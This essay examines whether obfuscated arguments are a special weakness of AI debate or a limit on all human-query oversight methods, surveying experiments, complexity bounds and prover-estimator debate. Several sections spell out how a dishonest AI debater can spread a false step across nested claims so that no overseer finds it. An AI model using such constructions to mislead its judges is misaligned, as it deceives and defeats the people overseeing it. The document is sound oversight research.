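# Is obfuscation a special weakness of debate, or do all AI oversight methods share it?

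## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find, and the methods compared

An oversight method is a way for people to judge or train an AI whose work they cannot fully check on their own. In debate, one such method, two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the AI that won. Proponents hope that a lie is hard to defend when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws in it.

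Barnes and Christiano had been testing debate with people in place of the AIs, and in *Debate update* (late 2020) they described a kind of argument that can defeat this hope. It reaches a false conclusion through many plausible steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can say which step is wrong, so the honest one cannot show the judge the error. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, still describes the problem as the major obstacle for earlier debate designs.

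People often cite obfuscated arguments as a reason to doubt debate in particular. Whether that is fair depends on how such arguments affect other oversight methods, and on what "in particular" means.

### Why people need help

Training requires a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones, and the obvious source is a person who reviews them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives two cases where human review is not enough. A person who understands Go less well than AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, has no good way to grade its moves. Expert lawyers could in principle check a legal contract of several thousand pages, but grading even one would be prohibitively expensive.

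Grading by appearance instead is harmful. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report on the debate experiments that OpenAI ran in 2019, compare it to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has an incentive to be lazy and give wrong answers that look good. They also mention a real case in which an agent in a 3D simulator learned the wrong behavior because it looked right in the 2D clip that the human evaluator saw.

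Barnes and Christiano set the ambitious goal of finding a mechanism that lets people learn anything the model knows. Here, a model "knows" an answer if it can find that answer efficiently, whether or not it would report it.

### Six methods

The most familiar method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. The raters usually see little besides the answers.

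In process supervision, a rater or a trained reward model scores each step of the reasoning, whereas ordinary RLHF scores the result. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for process supervision comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and code generation. The paper favors the method where somebody can verify the answer to a single step locally.

In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer before a judge, with no opponent. Researchers introduced it as a baseline for debate, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that it also matches the everyday situation in which a person decides whether to accept what a single model has told them. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters choose the AI's answer and, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes, choose the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, which *On scalable oversight with weak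 LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested alongside debate, the AI chooses its own answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) treats the assigned version as a simplified model of oversight in RLHF, because in both a supervisor evaluates a case without a critic's help.

Debate adds the critic. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and the judge gives a verdict. The transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser argued well and raised the criticisms that mattered, as Barnes explained to the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021.

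Amplification splits a hard question into easier ones, has models answer those, and combines the answers. Barnes's example is the question of where to go on holiday. One copy of the model looks up flight prices, another looks up the climate, another checks whether the passport is in order, and each can split its own question further. A debate on the same question would cover far fewer of these points. One AI proposes a destination, and the other objects that the passport won't be ready in time. The first replies that an expedited passport costs less than the more expensive flight to the rival destination, and the judge only has to decide whether that reply is right.

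Interpretability-based oversight judges a model by its internal computations rather than by what it writes. Shah and colleagues hope it could reveal whether a model's stated explanation matches the reasoning that produced the answer, but they said in April 2025 that the research had not yet made such uses possible.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

An argument is obfuscated when the AIs know that its conclusion is false but none of them knows which step is false. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post, describes this in terms of subproblems, where both debaters know that at least one of the answers is incorrect but neither knows which one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) adds that finding the flaw is computationally intractable for both. Under the classic rules, a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the opposing argument loses, so a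 dishonest debater can use such an argument to force at least a draw. Even a draw is a problem, because a method that keeps producing draws gives no training signal.

A person can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. This happened to Barnes in 2019 while she was playing both sides of a debate about two pipes squirting water. She was sure that, ignoring friction, both had to squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could invoke the Bernoulli principle, by which faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to conclude that one pipe squirts farther. The honest side was fairly confident that this was wrong but could not find the mistake. Her confidence came from the perpetual motion argument, which didn't show where the Bernoulli argument failed.

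Barnes and Christiano also require that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that the opponent ought to be able to show a flaw if one existed. Otherwise, the judge could discount any argument too tangled to inspect.

A missed flaw is a milder problem: the judge overlooks it, but some available expert or model could point it out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate should deal with one. An AI submits a large change to a piece of software. A second AI, acting as reviewer, claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step. The reviewer picks out one step, a call to a library, and claims that the library does not behave as the trace assumes. The first AI cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes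 a different version from the one in production. Now the judge only has to look up a version number. The judge would never have found the bug alone, but the reviewer could, and the debate narrowed the dispute to a question that a person can settle.

Many tests of debate have used reading-comprehension questions where the debaters can see the whole text and the judge sees only the quotes they choose to show. Shah and colleagues list several. A debater can usually find the passage that refutes the opponent, so these tests measure how well a method deals with flaws that the judge would miss but a critic can find. A good score is no evidence of how the method handles arguments whose flaws the critic can't find either.

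Some arguments contain a flaw that the author planted and knows about. These flaws are dangerous when nobody opposes the author, but debate has a way to expose them. Barnes and colleagues assume that debaters who are copies of one model know the same things, so the opponent can go straight to the planted step. Barnes described to Filan a rule that uses this shared knowledge, under which a debater can give up a small part of its score to choose which claim the debate examines next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is gives up points a few times, reaches the mistake, and recovers the points by winning. A dishonest debater searching a sound argument keeps losing points and finds nothing. The same happens to an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument, because it doesn't know where the flaw is.

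An obfuscated argument is hard to refute because the honest debater can't tell which half contains the mistake, and this can be true even of a two-line argument. Length isn't the problem. Honest arguments can be enormous too, and debate exists largely to make them usable. If an argument has 64 steps and the honest debater can always tell which half of what remains contains the mistake, six choices narrow it down to a single step (64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1).

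### No factor below X, no factor above X

In Barnes and Christiano's two-line example, two debaters argue about whether the number RSA-2048, the product of two large primes, has factors. Mathematicians can show that it does without being able to find them.

The honest debater runs a primality test, reports that the number is composite, and gives a proof that the test is reliable: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never goes wrong when it identifies a composite. The dishonest debater chooses some number X and makes two claims:

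1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

If both claims were true, the number would have no factors, so the honest debater knows that at least one is false. But the dishonest debater has picked X so that, as far as either of them can tell, the two claims are about equally likely to be the false one. Anyone who could reliably tell which claim to object to, for one range after another, could narrow the range down to a factor of RSA-2048. The honest debater can't do this, and so can only reply that one of the claims must be wrong.

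The dishonest debater can also reply that the other side's proof about the primality test contains a mistake, without knowing where it is. If the judge has each side expand its steps, both debates arrive at a small statement that one debater asserts and the other calls probably right, with a slight chance of error. Such a statement is always correct in the honest argument and nearly always correct in the dishonest one.

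The authors did not think this example would cause trouble in a debate, because the two arguments look too different. An honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding an error in the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. Failure to find an error is therefore real evidence for the proof, while failure to find a factor gives the judge very little evidence. The example thus meets the two conditions on the debaters but not the one on the judge. One could also ban arguments that rest on a notoriously hard search. The worry is about arguments that can't be recognized as depending on one.

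### Making any one step unlikely to be the false one

Barnes and Christiano use a construction in formal logic to show how far a debater can spread suspicion across the steps of a flawed argument. The debater must defend a false claim F, and picks a statement A that, as far as anyone in the debate knows, has a 50% chance of being true. The debater then defends F by asserting both "A" and "A implies F".

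In logic, an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, "A implies F" is false if A is true, and true if A is false. So exactly one of the claims "A" and "A implies F" is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

Next the debater splits each of these claims again, using two more coin-flip statements, B and C. "A" becomes "B implies A" together with "(B implies A) implies A". "A implies F" becomes "C implies (A implies F)" together with "(C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)". Whatever the truth about A, B and C, one of the four claims is false and the other three are true:

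| A | B | C | The one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | either | B implies A |
| false | false | either | (B implies A) implies A |
| true | either | true | C implies (A implies F) |
| true | either | false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

Each row has a probability of 25%. The second split takes its clumsy form so that splitting a sound branch of the argument never adds a false claim. If the debater supported A with plain "B" and "B implies A", B might be false even where A is true, and an opponent could find that false step by chance. "B implies A" is true whenever A is, so however often the debater splits the argument, its bottom level never contains more than one false claim.

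Each further round doubles the number of claims and halves the chance that any given claim is the false one. After six rounds there are 64 claims, each with about a 1.6% chance of being false. After ten there are 1,024, and the chance is below 0.1%. The clearest difference from a planted flaw is that the debater never learns where the false claim is and doesn't need to. The procedure places it by a series of coin flips that nobody in the debate has seen.

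These nested implications would look peculiar to a judge, so Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for ordinary language. The debater starts with an answer to defend and looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to be substantial enough that assuming it when it is false helps the case, and it has to sound like something an honest debater would assert. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the process to defend the sub-claim, and so on. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected a set of relevant, unchallenged falsehoods that make it easy to defend a false answer.

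### The physics debates of 2020

The recipe came out of experiments with human debaters and judges. The debaters were members of the research group and paid contractors, and they knew more physics than the judges. The researchers recruited the judges online. The first judges judged poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention, so the team wrote a screening test. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement kept out people who might already have known the answers.

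The questions were short and treacherous. Many came from a book called *Thinking Physics*, for example: an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and when it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? In 2019 the team had set itself the target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, or let "the iceberg" mean the ice alone in one place and the ice plus the air in another. The researchers met these tricks with new rules. They made each round concern one specific claim, and they let a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, a copy that could not know which meaning would later be convenient. (With human debaters they had to approximate the copying.)

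The new rules did not prevent obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano report that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and that, as far as they could tell, this was possible for all the physics questions they had been studying. They wrote out example arguments for three problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, as trees of sub-questions. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in these trees without looking over every node, and nothing at the early branches indicated which half contained it.

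The authors considered two signs that might help a judge spot an obfuscated argument, but honest arguments often share them. The first is that an obfuscated argument does not reflect how anybody would actually have come to believe the conclusion. Honest arguments often don't either, because an expert reaches the answer through shortcuts and physical intuition, and then has to justify those intuitions to a lay judge or build a longer argument that avoids them. The second is that obfuscated arguments are long and need every part to hold, which was also true of the honest ones. An honest tree drawn up for comparison had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. At its end points the debaters' positions were close, with the widest gap being about 100% against 96%. A judge would often have needed 99% confidence or more to side with the honest debater, which the authors thought was probably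 too much to ask. In another honest tree, about icebergs, they conceded that the honest side would probably lose if the judge happened to examine one particular node.

So in both cases the judge faces a complicated argument and two debaters, one who says the chance of an error is low enough to trust the argument and one who says it is too high. Any step the judge examines is certain to be correct in one case and almost certain to be correct in the other.

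Brown-Cohen and colleagues read this evidence as a sign that obfuscation is more than a theoretical concern, and a likely attractor state in some settings, meaning a pattern that debaters would tend to drift into. Barnes was more careful, telling Filan that the group had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the trick works. They had come up with a number of these arguments, looked them over informally, and concluded that with practice one could probably get good at producing them. When a reader of the original post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". The authors also found the tactic less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many other ways to cause confusion.

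A better physicist, then, might have found some of the flaws, which would mean they were only missed. Barnes said that an argument about mechanics might strike her as fishy because an argument from energy is usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable strategy looks like. Her instinct wouldn't have helped the judge much, since it comes from working through many problems and is hard to defend step by step. The experiments do support the claim that arguments with hard-to-find flaws are easy enough to write, in ordinary language and about ordinary physics, that researchers looking for honest play to win kept running into them. The claim that no equally able expert could find the errors rests more on the logic of the construction than on a test.

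### Sixty-four steps

A small example helps compare the methods. An argument has 64 steps, one of which is false, and the conclusion follows only if all of them hold. The judge can check any step perfectly but has time to check only 8.

In the missed-flaw case, some AI knows which step is false and has a reason to point it out, so the judge needs only one of its 8 checks.

If nobody knows which step is false, the judge can only pick steps at random or follow a debater who is also picking at random. If the judge checks 8 of the 64 steps, the chance of including the false one is 12.5%. In the other 87.5% of cases, the judge finds only correct steps, which is also what happens every time with a sound argument. Suppose the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have one false step. Eight accurate checks that find no error raise the probability that it is sound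 only from 50% to about 53%, since 1/(1 + 0.875) is 0.533.

The example is easier for the judge than real cases would be. A judge can't check every step of a physics argument perfectly, and a real argument may have many more than 64 steps. The example assumes exactly one false step, which is the worst case for a random search and the case that the logical construction produces after six rounds.

### What "special to debate" could mean

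The complaint that obfuscation is a special weakness of debate can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The claim that obfuscation is a special weakness of debate could mean that only debate fails. Barnes and Christiano never held this view, and their post already describes the problem as a possible limitation of amplification too. One other method that accepts the 64-step argument as often as debate does would refute the claim.

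Calling obfuscation a special weakness of debate could mean that debate fails worse than other methods, either because it accepts more false conclusions from the same arguments or because training an AI to win debates produces more arguments whose flaw nobody can find. Barnes compared debate with amplification on a related worry, that very capable AIs will learn to make arguments that people wrongly find convincing. She told Filan that if this problem exists, debate will have it and amplification might. But she was talking about persuasion, where the judge's psychology is at fault, and the methods may not rank in the same order for obfuscation. Showing that obfuscation affects debate more would require measurements, or at least an account of what each method rewards.

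A special weakness could also mean that debate loses the advantage for which researchers proposed it. A judge was supposed to be able to follow one short path through an enormous argument and trust the rest, because an opponent who knew of a flaw would have led the judge to it. In the example, the judge would check one step and rely on the critic for the other 63. If the critic cannot find the flaw, the judge has to check most of the steps, and Barnes and Christiano observe that anyone who can do this doesn't need a debate. Both sides could write out their whole proof, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through it. Proven limits on what any checker can do with few human judgments are relevant to how much of the advantage better debate rules could restore. A rater in RLHF never had this advantage, so debate could be no worse than RLHF at catching obfuscated arguments and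 still lose more because of them.

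## How much any checker can verify with few human judgments

Theorists have worked out roughly how many questions people must answer before anyone should trust a long argument. The number depends on how many steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, and much less on whether the argument is made in a debate. A debate opponent can save people a lot of work, but only if it finds the flaw.

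### Human judgment as a black box

The theory treats human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers that a program can query but cannot look inside. The program submits a yes-or-no question, such as whether a study has an obvious methodological flaw, and receives the answer in a single step. The AIs and the judge are all programs that can query the oracle. An AI's query stands for its prediction of what a person would answer, since nobody could ask a person at every step of the AI's reasoning. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgment this way.

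The black box of human judgment is also the theoretical reason for having two AIs. A theorem from the early 1990s shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of the right answer to any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. The method needs a full mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has such a description of a person's judgment. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, showed that two opposed provers can cover the same class without such a description. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives this as the reason researchers turned to debate.

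### From PSPACE to MA

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding who wins a board game from a given position if both sides play perfectly. There are far too many possible continuations to write down, but a computer can explore them while remembering only one line of play at a time. Similarly, in a debate, one debater makes a claim, the other chooses which part to attack, and the judge sees only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument. If both debaters play perfectly, that one line is enough to settle the question.

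Barnes and Christiano extended the result to a still larger class, NEXP, by adding the rule that lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. A question is in NEXP if a "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked step by step, though the proof may be exponentially long. This suggested that debate could reward the correct answer whenever a person could understand each step of the argument, even if nobody could read all of it.

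The judge would also have very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can decide a debate about a computation of s elementary logical operations by reading log₂(s) + 3 bits of the question and the debate record. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the judge can read so little only because the opponent points to one that it says is wrong. If there are about a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which one the opponent means, then three more for its output and two inputs.

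These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which Barnes and Christiano never expected to have. They hoped an AI could use its own concepts to work through arguments that are exponentially large in human terms, and spell out for the judge only the parts that mattered. After their experiments, they called this hope overly optimistic. They concluded that if debaters have only realistic computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, for Merlin and Arthur. For conclusions in this class, Merlin, who is clever but untrustworthy, provides one complete written proof, and Arthur, who may flip coins to decide what to check, goes through it in a reasonable time.

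In practical terms, somebody has to be able to write down the whole proof. A reader of the original post suggested that each debater write a detailed argument in language the judge understands, and that the other debater quote the unsupported passages. The reply was that this works and is close to how one might run debate in practice, but it doesn't get beyond MA.

Barnes and Christiano thought the loss mattered in practice. Experts are justified in being 90% confident about many questions for which they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson can check at every step. The Bernoulli debate about the two squirting pipes was a small example.

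### How many steps have to be wrong

Some long arguments are much easier to check than others. Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers (at least 50) are correct and support it, and a prover (the AI defending the claim) says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, the prover must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, because 16 errors would still leave 50 papers that qualify. So a checker who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of picking one the prover is wrong about.

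If the prover says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error is enough to overturn it. A checker who picks one of the 50 at random may have only a 2% chance of finding that error.

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, is the inverse of this chance. It is 66/17, or about 4, in the first case and 50 in the second. For an argument whose q steps must all hold, ρ is q, so the 64-step argument has a ρ of 64. If the prover instead offers q reasons that are each sufficient, the conclusion is false only if every reason is false. Checking any one reason then exposes the error, so ρ is 1.

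The general definition also covers arguments in which some steps matter more than others. A set of the prover's answers to the sub-questions is sensitive if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Each answer gets a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest total weight that allows this. In the first example, every sensitive set contains at least 17 of the 66 papers, so a weight of 1/17 on each is enough, and the total is 66/17. In a chain where every step must hold, each step is a sensitive set on its own and needs a weight of 1, so the total is q.

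The checker can use the same weights to search for a false answer, by picking an answer at random with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the false answers together form a sensitive set, since correcting them would correct the conclusion. Their combined weight is therefore at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so the checker picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The checker needs to know how the conclusion depends on the answers, but not which answers are false.

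A stable argument is one with a low ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability by how errors spread. If each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion flips with probability at most ρε. If each answer has a 1% chance of error, the 66-paper argument fails at most about 4% of the time, while the 64-step chain could fail 64% of the time. An earlier version of their paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and corrected the definition, and the corrected condition is equivalent to a bound on ρ.

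Most arguments split more than once. Whether a paper is correct depends on its data and its statistics, and each of those depends on further claims. If an argument has d levels of splitting and the same ρ at each, a random descent from the top reaches a false claim at the bottom with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. The difference between stable and unstable arguments is then very large, even with only three levels:

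| How each claim depends on the claims below it | ρ | Claims at the bottom level | Scale of checks needed (ρ^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, with 66 said to be true | 3.9 | 970,299 | 59 |
| Majority of 99, with 50 said to be true | 50 | 970,299 | 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 970,299 | 970,299 |
| All 4 must be true | 4 | 64 | 64 |

The last row is the 64-step argument, grouped into fours. Checking it takes about as much work as checking the stable argument in the first row, which has almost a million claims at the bottom. Grouping the 64 steps differently doesn't help, because six levels of two and one level of 64 both multiply out to 64. The last column shows roughly how much work each argument takes to check. In the first row, a single descent has at least a 1 in 59 chance of catching a false conclusion, so about 175 descents catch it with 95% probability.

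### A debate that searches at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, 2026) turns this search into rules for a debate. The prover answers the question, splits it into sub-questions and answers those too. If the sub-answers don't support the main answer under the agreed rule (a majority vote, say), the prover loses at once. The opponent then computes ρ, and the prover also loses if ρ is above a fixed limit. Otherwise the opponent uses the weights to pick a sub-question at random, and the prover has to split that one the same way. After d levels, a person judges the single claim that remains.

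An honest prover always wins if it can find a way to split the question that stays under the limit and can answer every sub-question that comes up. A prover whose answer is wrong loses each run with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever it does, so repeating the debate somewhat more than ρ^d times will almost certainly catch it.

Under the original rules, the opponent had to find the flawed step, which it can't do in an obfuscated argument. Under these rules, the opponent only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to sample from it. However, the prover may not use sensitive arguments, even sound ones. The paper considers this restriction natural and argues that one should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at each step but fails if one of those judgments is wrong.

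### Why a cleverer checker would not help much

Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can need far fewer checks than the random search, as long as human judgment is a black box. Their theorem concerns an argument with d levels and a ρ at least as high as some fixed value at every split. The checker sees the whole argument, can question the prover without limit, and can choose each question to the oracle based on earlier answers. If it asks the oracle at most m questions, there is always a version of the facts that makes the conclusion false but that the checker can hardly distinguish from the version that makes it true. The probability that the checker accepts the argument differs between the two versions by at most m/ρ^d.

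The proof starts from the questions the checker tends to ask when the argument is sound. With only m questions, it can't ask about every part of the argument often, so it rarely asks about some set of bottom-level claims that would change the conclusion if they were all reversed. If they are all reversed, the checker sees the same things as before, and so behaves the same way, until it asks about one of them.

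For the 64-step argument and a judge with 8 checks, the limit is 8/64, or 12.5%. A checker that always accepts the sound version must therefore accept some false version at least 87.5% of the time. A judge who checks 8 steps at random achieves the same rate, so no strategy does better than random picking. To accept the sound argument 90% of the time and reject the false one 90% of the time, a checker needs a gap of 80 percentage points between its acceptance rates, which requires checking at least 52 of the 64 steps.

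The idea behind this result comes from Barnes and Christiano, who wrote in 2020 that one could trust an argument only when a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws. The new theorem gives the exact trade-off between an argument's size and the number of flaws it takes to make it wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ρ^d scale was already known from research on how many queries it takes to compute a function. They adapted it to the case in which an untrusted prover presents an argument and answers questions about it.

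The proof doesn't depend on debate's rules, such as who speaks first, how the debaters score points or how many rounds there are. To make the result as strong as possible, it assumes that the opponent is honest and combines the opponent and the judge into one checker, so m is the total number of questions they ask. The same limit applies to a rater who reads a finished answer, a person who marks each step, and a system that splits a question and sends the pieces to people, as long as the verdict depends only on the argument and on human answers about its steps. The theorem doesn't cover methods that look at a model's internals, which may use other information.

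So the difficulty of checking a long, unstable argument with few human judgments is not specific to debate. The theorem limits how well any of these methods can do, but it doesn't show that they all get equally close to that limit.

### What the limit assumes

The strongest assumption is that human judgment is a black box. Under this assumption, the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another unless the argument connects them. But real judgments have patterns that a checker could use. Someone who rejects an inference at step 12, for example, will probably reject the same kind of inference at step 40. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could open the box completely, since that would require reading the code behind a person's judgment. But they leave open whether some weaker assumption about people would lead to better protocols.

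The theorem also requires all the questions at the bottom of the argument to be different. If the question were the same at all 64 steps, one check would settle them all. Real arguments often rely on the same fact or lemma many times, which makes them easier to check than their length suggests.

Finally, this is a worst-case result. For each checker, some placement of the false claims defeats it, but most flawed arguments may not have their flaws there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that code reviewers can often estimate from a program's structure where the bugs are likely to be, even when they can't identify a specific bug. However, a dishonest debater can aim for the worst case, and can reach it by using the coin-flip construction.

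The limit also applies to one particular argument. The same conclusion may have another argument with a much lower ρ, and an honest prover needs to find only one such argument.

### Proofs from a single AI

If debate has no special power over unstable arguments, stable ones may not need a debate at all. In July 2026, Chen, Kalai and Xi published protocols that replace the two debaters with one untrusted prover, which convinces a checker that has access to human judgment. Debate works only if the two models have equal abilities, training gives them the right incentives and one of them is truthful, and they doubt that these assumptions are realistic. Their protocols work in two settings.

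In the first setting, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers change. The prover claims to have a complete list of the questions the computation would ask people, with their answers. It first sends a short checksum of the list, so that it can't change the list later without detection. The prover and checker then exchange messages to test whether the list leads to the claimed result, and the checker needs only a few entries to complete the test. It asks the prover for those entries and asks a person the same questions. Because the computation is robust, a false result requires many false answers, so this spot check is likely to find one.

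The version that requires the fewest human answers needs on the order of 1/ε of them, but it protects only against cheating provers with limited computing power. The 66-of-99 argument tolerates 16 wrong answers out of 99, or about 16%, so 1/ε is about 6. The 64-step chain tolerates none, so ε must be below 1/64 and the checker needs on the order of 64 answers. Li and colleagues point out that robustness in this sense is a special case of a low ρ. A single AI can therefore reduce the number of human answers about as much as a debate can, on much the same kind of argument. But it needs a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas debaters can work out how to split a question as they go.

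In the second setting, the computation can be arbitrarily unstable, but the oracle's answers must follow a low-degree polynomial. Such answers constrain one another, as two points determine a straight line, so the checker needs only one query in total instead of one per step. A standard technique can put any database into this form, and the web is one suggested example. Nobody has shown that human judgment has a structure like this. Still, the result shows how much the number of queries depends on the black-box assumption, which gives the checker no known structure to use.

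Without either condition, a single prover can't do this. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) study computations that query a random oracle, an idealized source whose answers are random and unrelated to one another. They prove that such computations in general have no succinct argument, meaning a proof that takes much less work to check than the computation takes to run. The intuition, as Chen and colleagues explain it, is that if a computation makes many queries and its result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to verify every answer.

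### What the second AI adds

A second AI with enough computing power can get around this impossibility. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2024, one AI writes out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. The other objects to one step, and a person judges that step. If the 64-step argument contains a false step and the opponent has enough computing power to check all 64, the judge needs only one of the 8 available checks, even though the argument is unstable.

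This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the bound counts the opponent's queries together with the judge's. The opponent has predicted a person's verdict on up to 64 steps, and the person has confirmed one of them. The total checking hasn't gone down, but nearly all of it has moved from the person to the AI. This is an advantage because human time is the scarce resource. A lone prover can't offer it, since nobody else has a reason to look for its mistakes.

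The drawback is that the AIs have to go through the whole argument. For the large software change, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the AI would have to fully document how and why every piece of the code works, so that it had answered every plausible criticism in advance. If each claim splits into 99 more, an argument with three levels has nearly a million claims at the bottom, which an AI may be able to write out. With ten levels it has about 9 × 10^19, far more than any AI could write out.

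The original hope for debate was that an opponent could skip almost all of this work by recognizing at each level which branch contains the mistake. When the argument is obfuscated, the opponent can neither recognize the branch nor feasibly search them all. It too can then only search at random, and the m/ρ^d limit applies to the opponent and the judge together. Debate in particular loses its hoped-for shortcut, but the limit is common to all methods that question people about steps.

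### Betting against an argument nobody can refute

Li and colleagues' protocol builds on prover-estimator debate, which deals with obfuscated arguments by no longer requiring the opponent to find the false step. Instead, the prover splits a claim into parts, and the opponent, called the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part whose estimate it disputes, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that part in the next round. The prover gains or loses points depending on whether later estimates, and finally a human verdict, match the direction it predicted.

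Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with 64 steps, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator says that the conclusion is false and gives each step a 1/64 chance of being the mistake. The prover has to pick a step and bet that the estimator is too pessimistic about it. In 63 cases out of 64 the step is correct and the prover gains 1/64 of a point. In the other case it loses 63/64 of a point, so on average it gains nothing. Being unable to name the false step therefore keeps the dishonest debater from winning, whereas under the classic rules it kept the honest debater from winning.

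Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any prover strategy, there is an estimator, with computing needs comparable to the prover's, that keeps the prover's average reward low if the prover often gives wrong answers. The proof doesn't establish whether training would find such an estimator, and it gives no practical way to build one, since the construction would need access to the correct answers. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so the guarantee is useful only when each split has a few parts. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, whereas Li and colleagues' protocol gives one for each question separately.

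The protocol also rejects sound arguments that are unstable. Suppose the designers set the rules for a ρ of 4 and the argument splits only once. An honest prover with a stable argument can then guarantee itself an average reward of 1/16 of a point, whatever the estimator does. But if the honest prover defends a true conclusion with a sound 64-step chain, a dishonest estimator can again say that the conclusion is false and give each step a 1/64 chance of being the mistake. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 1/64 on any single step, so the prover can earn only 1/64 of a point. The prover's rewards for the sound chain and the false one are both well below 1/16, and the protocol rejects both.

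In the paper's words, the protocol "errs on the side of safety" in such cases. It is sound whether or not the argument is stable, because it doesn't reward false conclusions. It is complete only for true conclusions that have a stable argument whose parts the prover can answer.

### Barnes's reply

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarized the first version of the protocol for other researchers. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Jacob Pfau, who had worked with Irving on the safety case for debate, asked why. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realized that these need only threaten completeness, so the paper should be a significant update for them. Barnes answered that she "was always thinking this was a completeness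 problem". The 2020 post was about how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and nothing in it ruled out a judge staying safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in that post.

She is right about those examples. The honest physics arguments were long and fragile, and if an honest debater has no other way to make its case, prover-estimator debate rejects them along with the dishonest ones. Barnes also noted that the stability condition is strict, since it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. But the protocol's soundness is still useful. Under the classic rules, a dishonest debater could force a draw with an obfuscated argument, and refusing all suspicious arguments by hand would require someone to recognize them. The new protocol refuses them automatically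 and still lets an honest debater win if it can find a stable argument.

How much debate loses therefore depends on how many true conclusions have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that an argument has a stable version whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support its most basic claims. Their construction uses repeated majority votes, an old technique for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. A person would then have to judge whether the evidence really is independent, which may be difficult. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AIs prove the mathematical sub-claims in a form a computer can verify and debate only the looser empirical ones.

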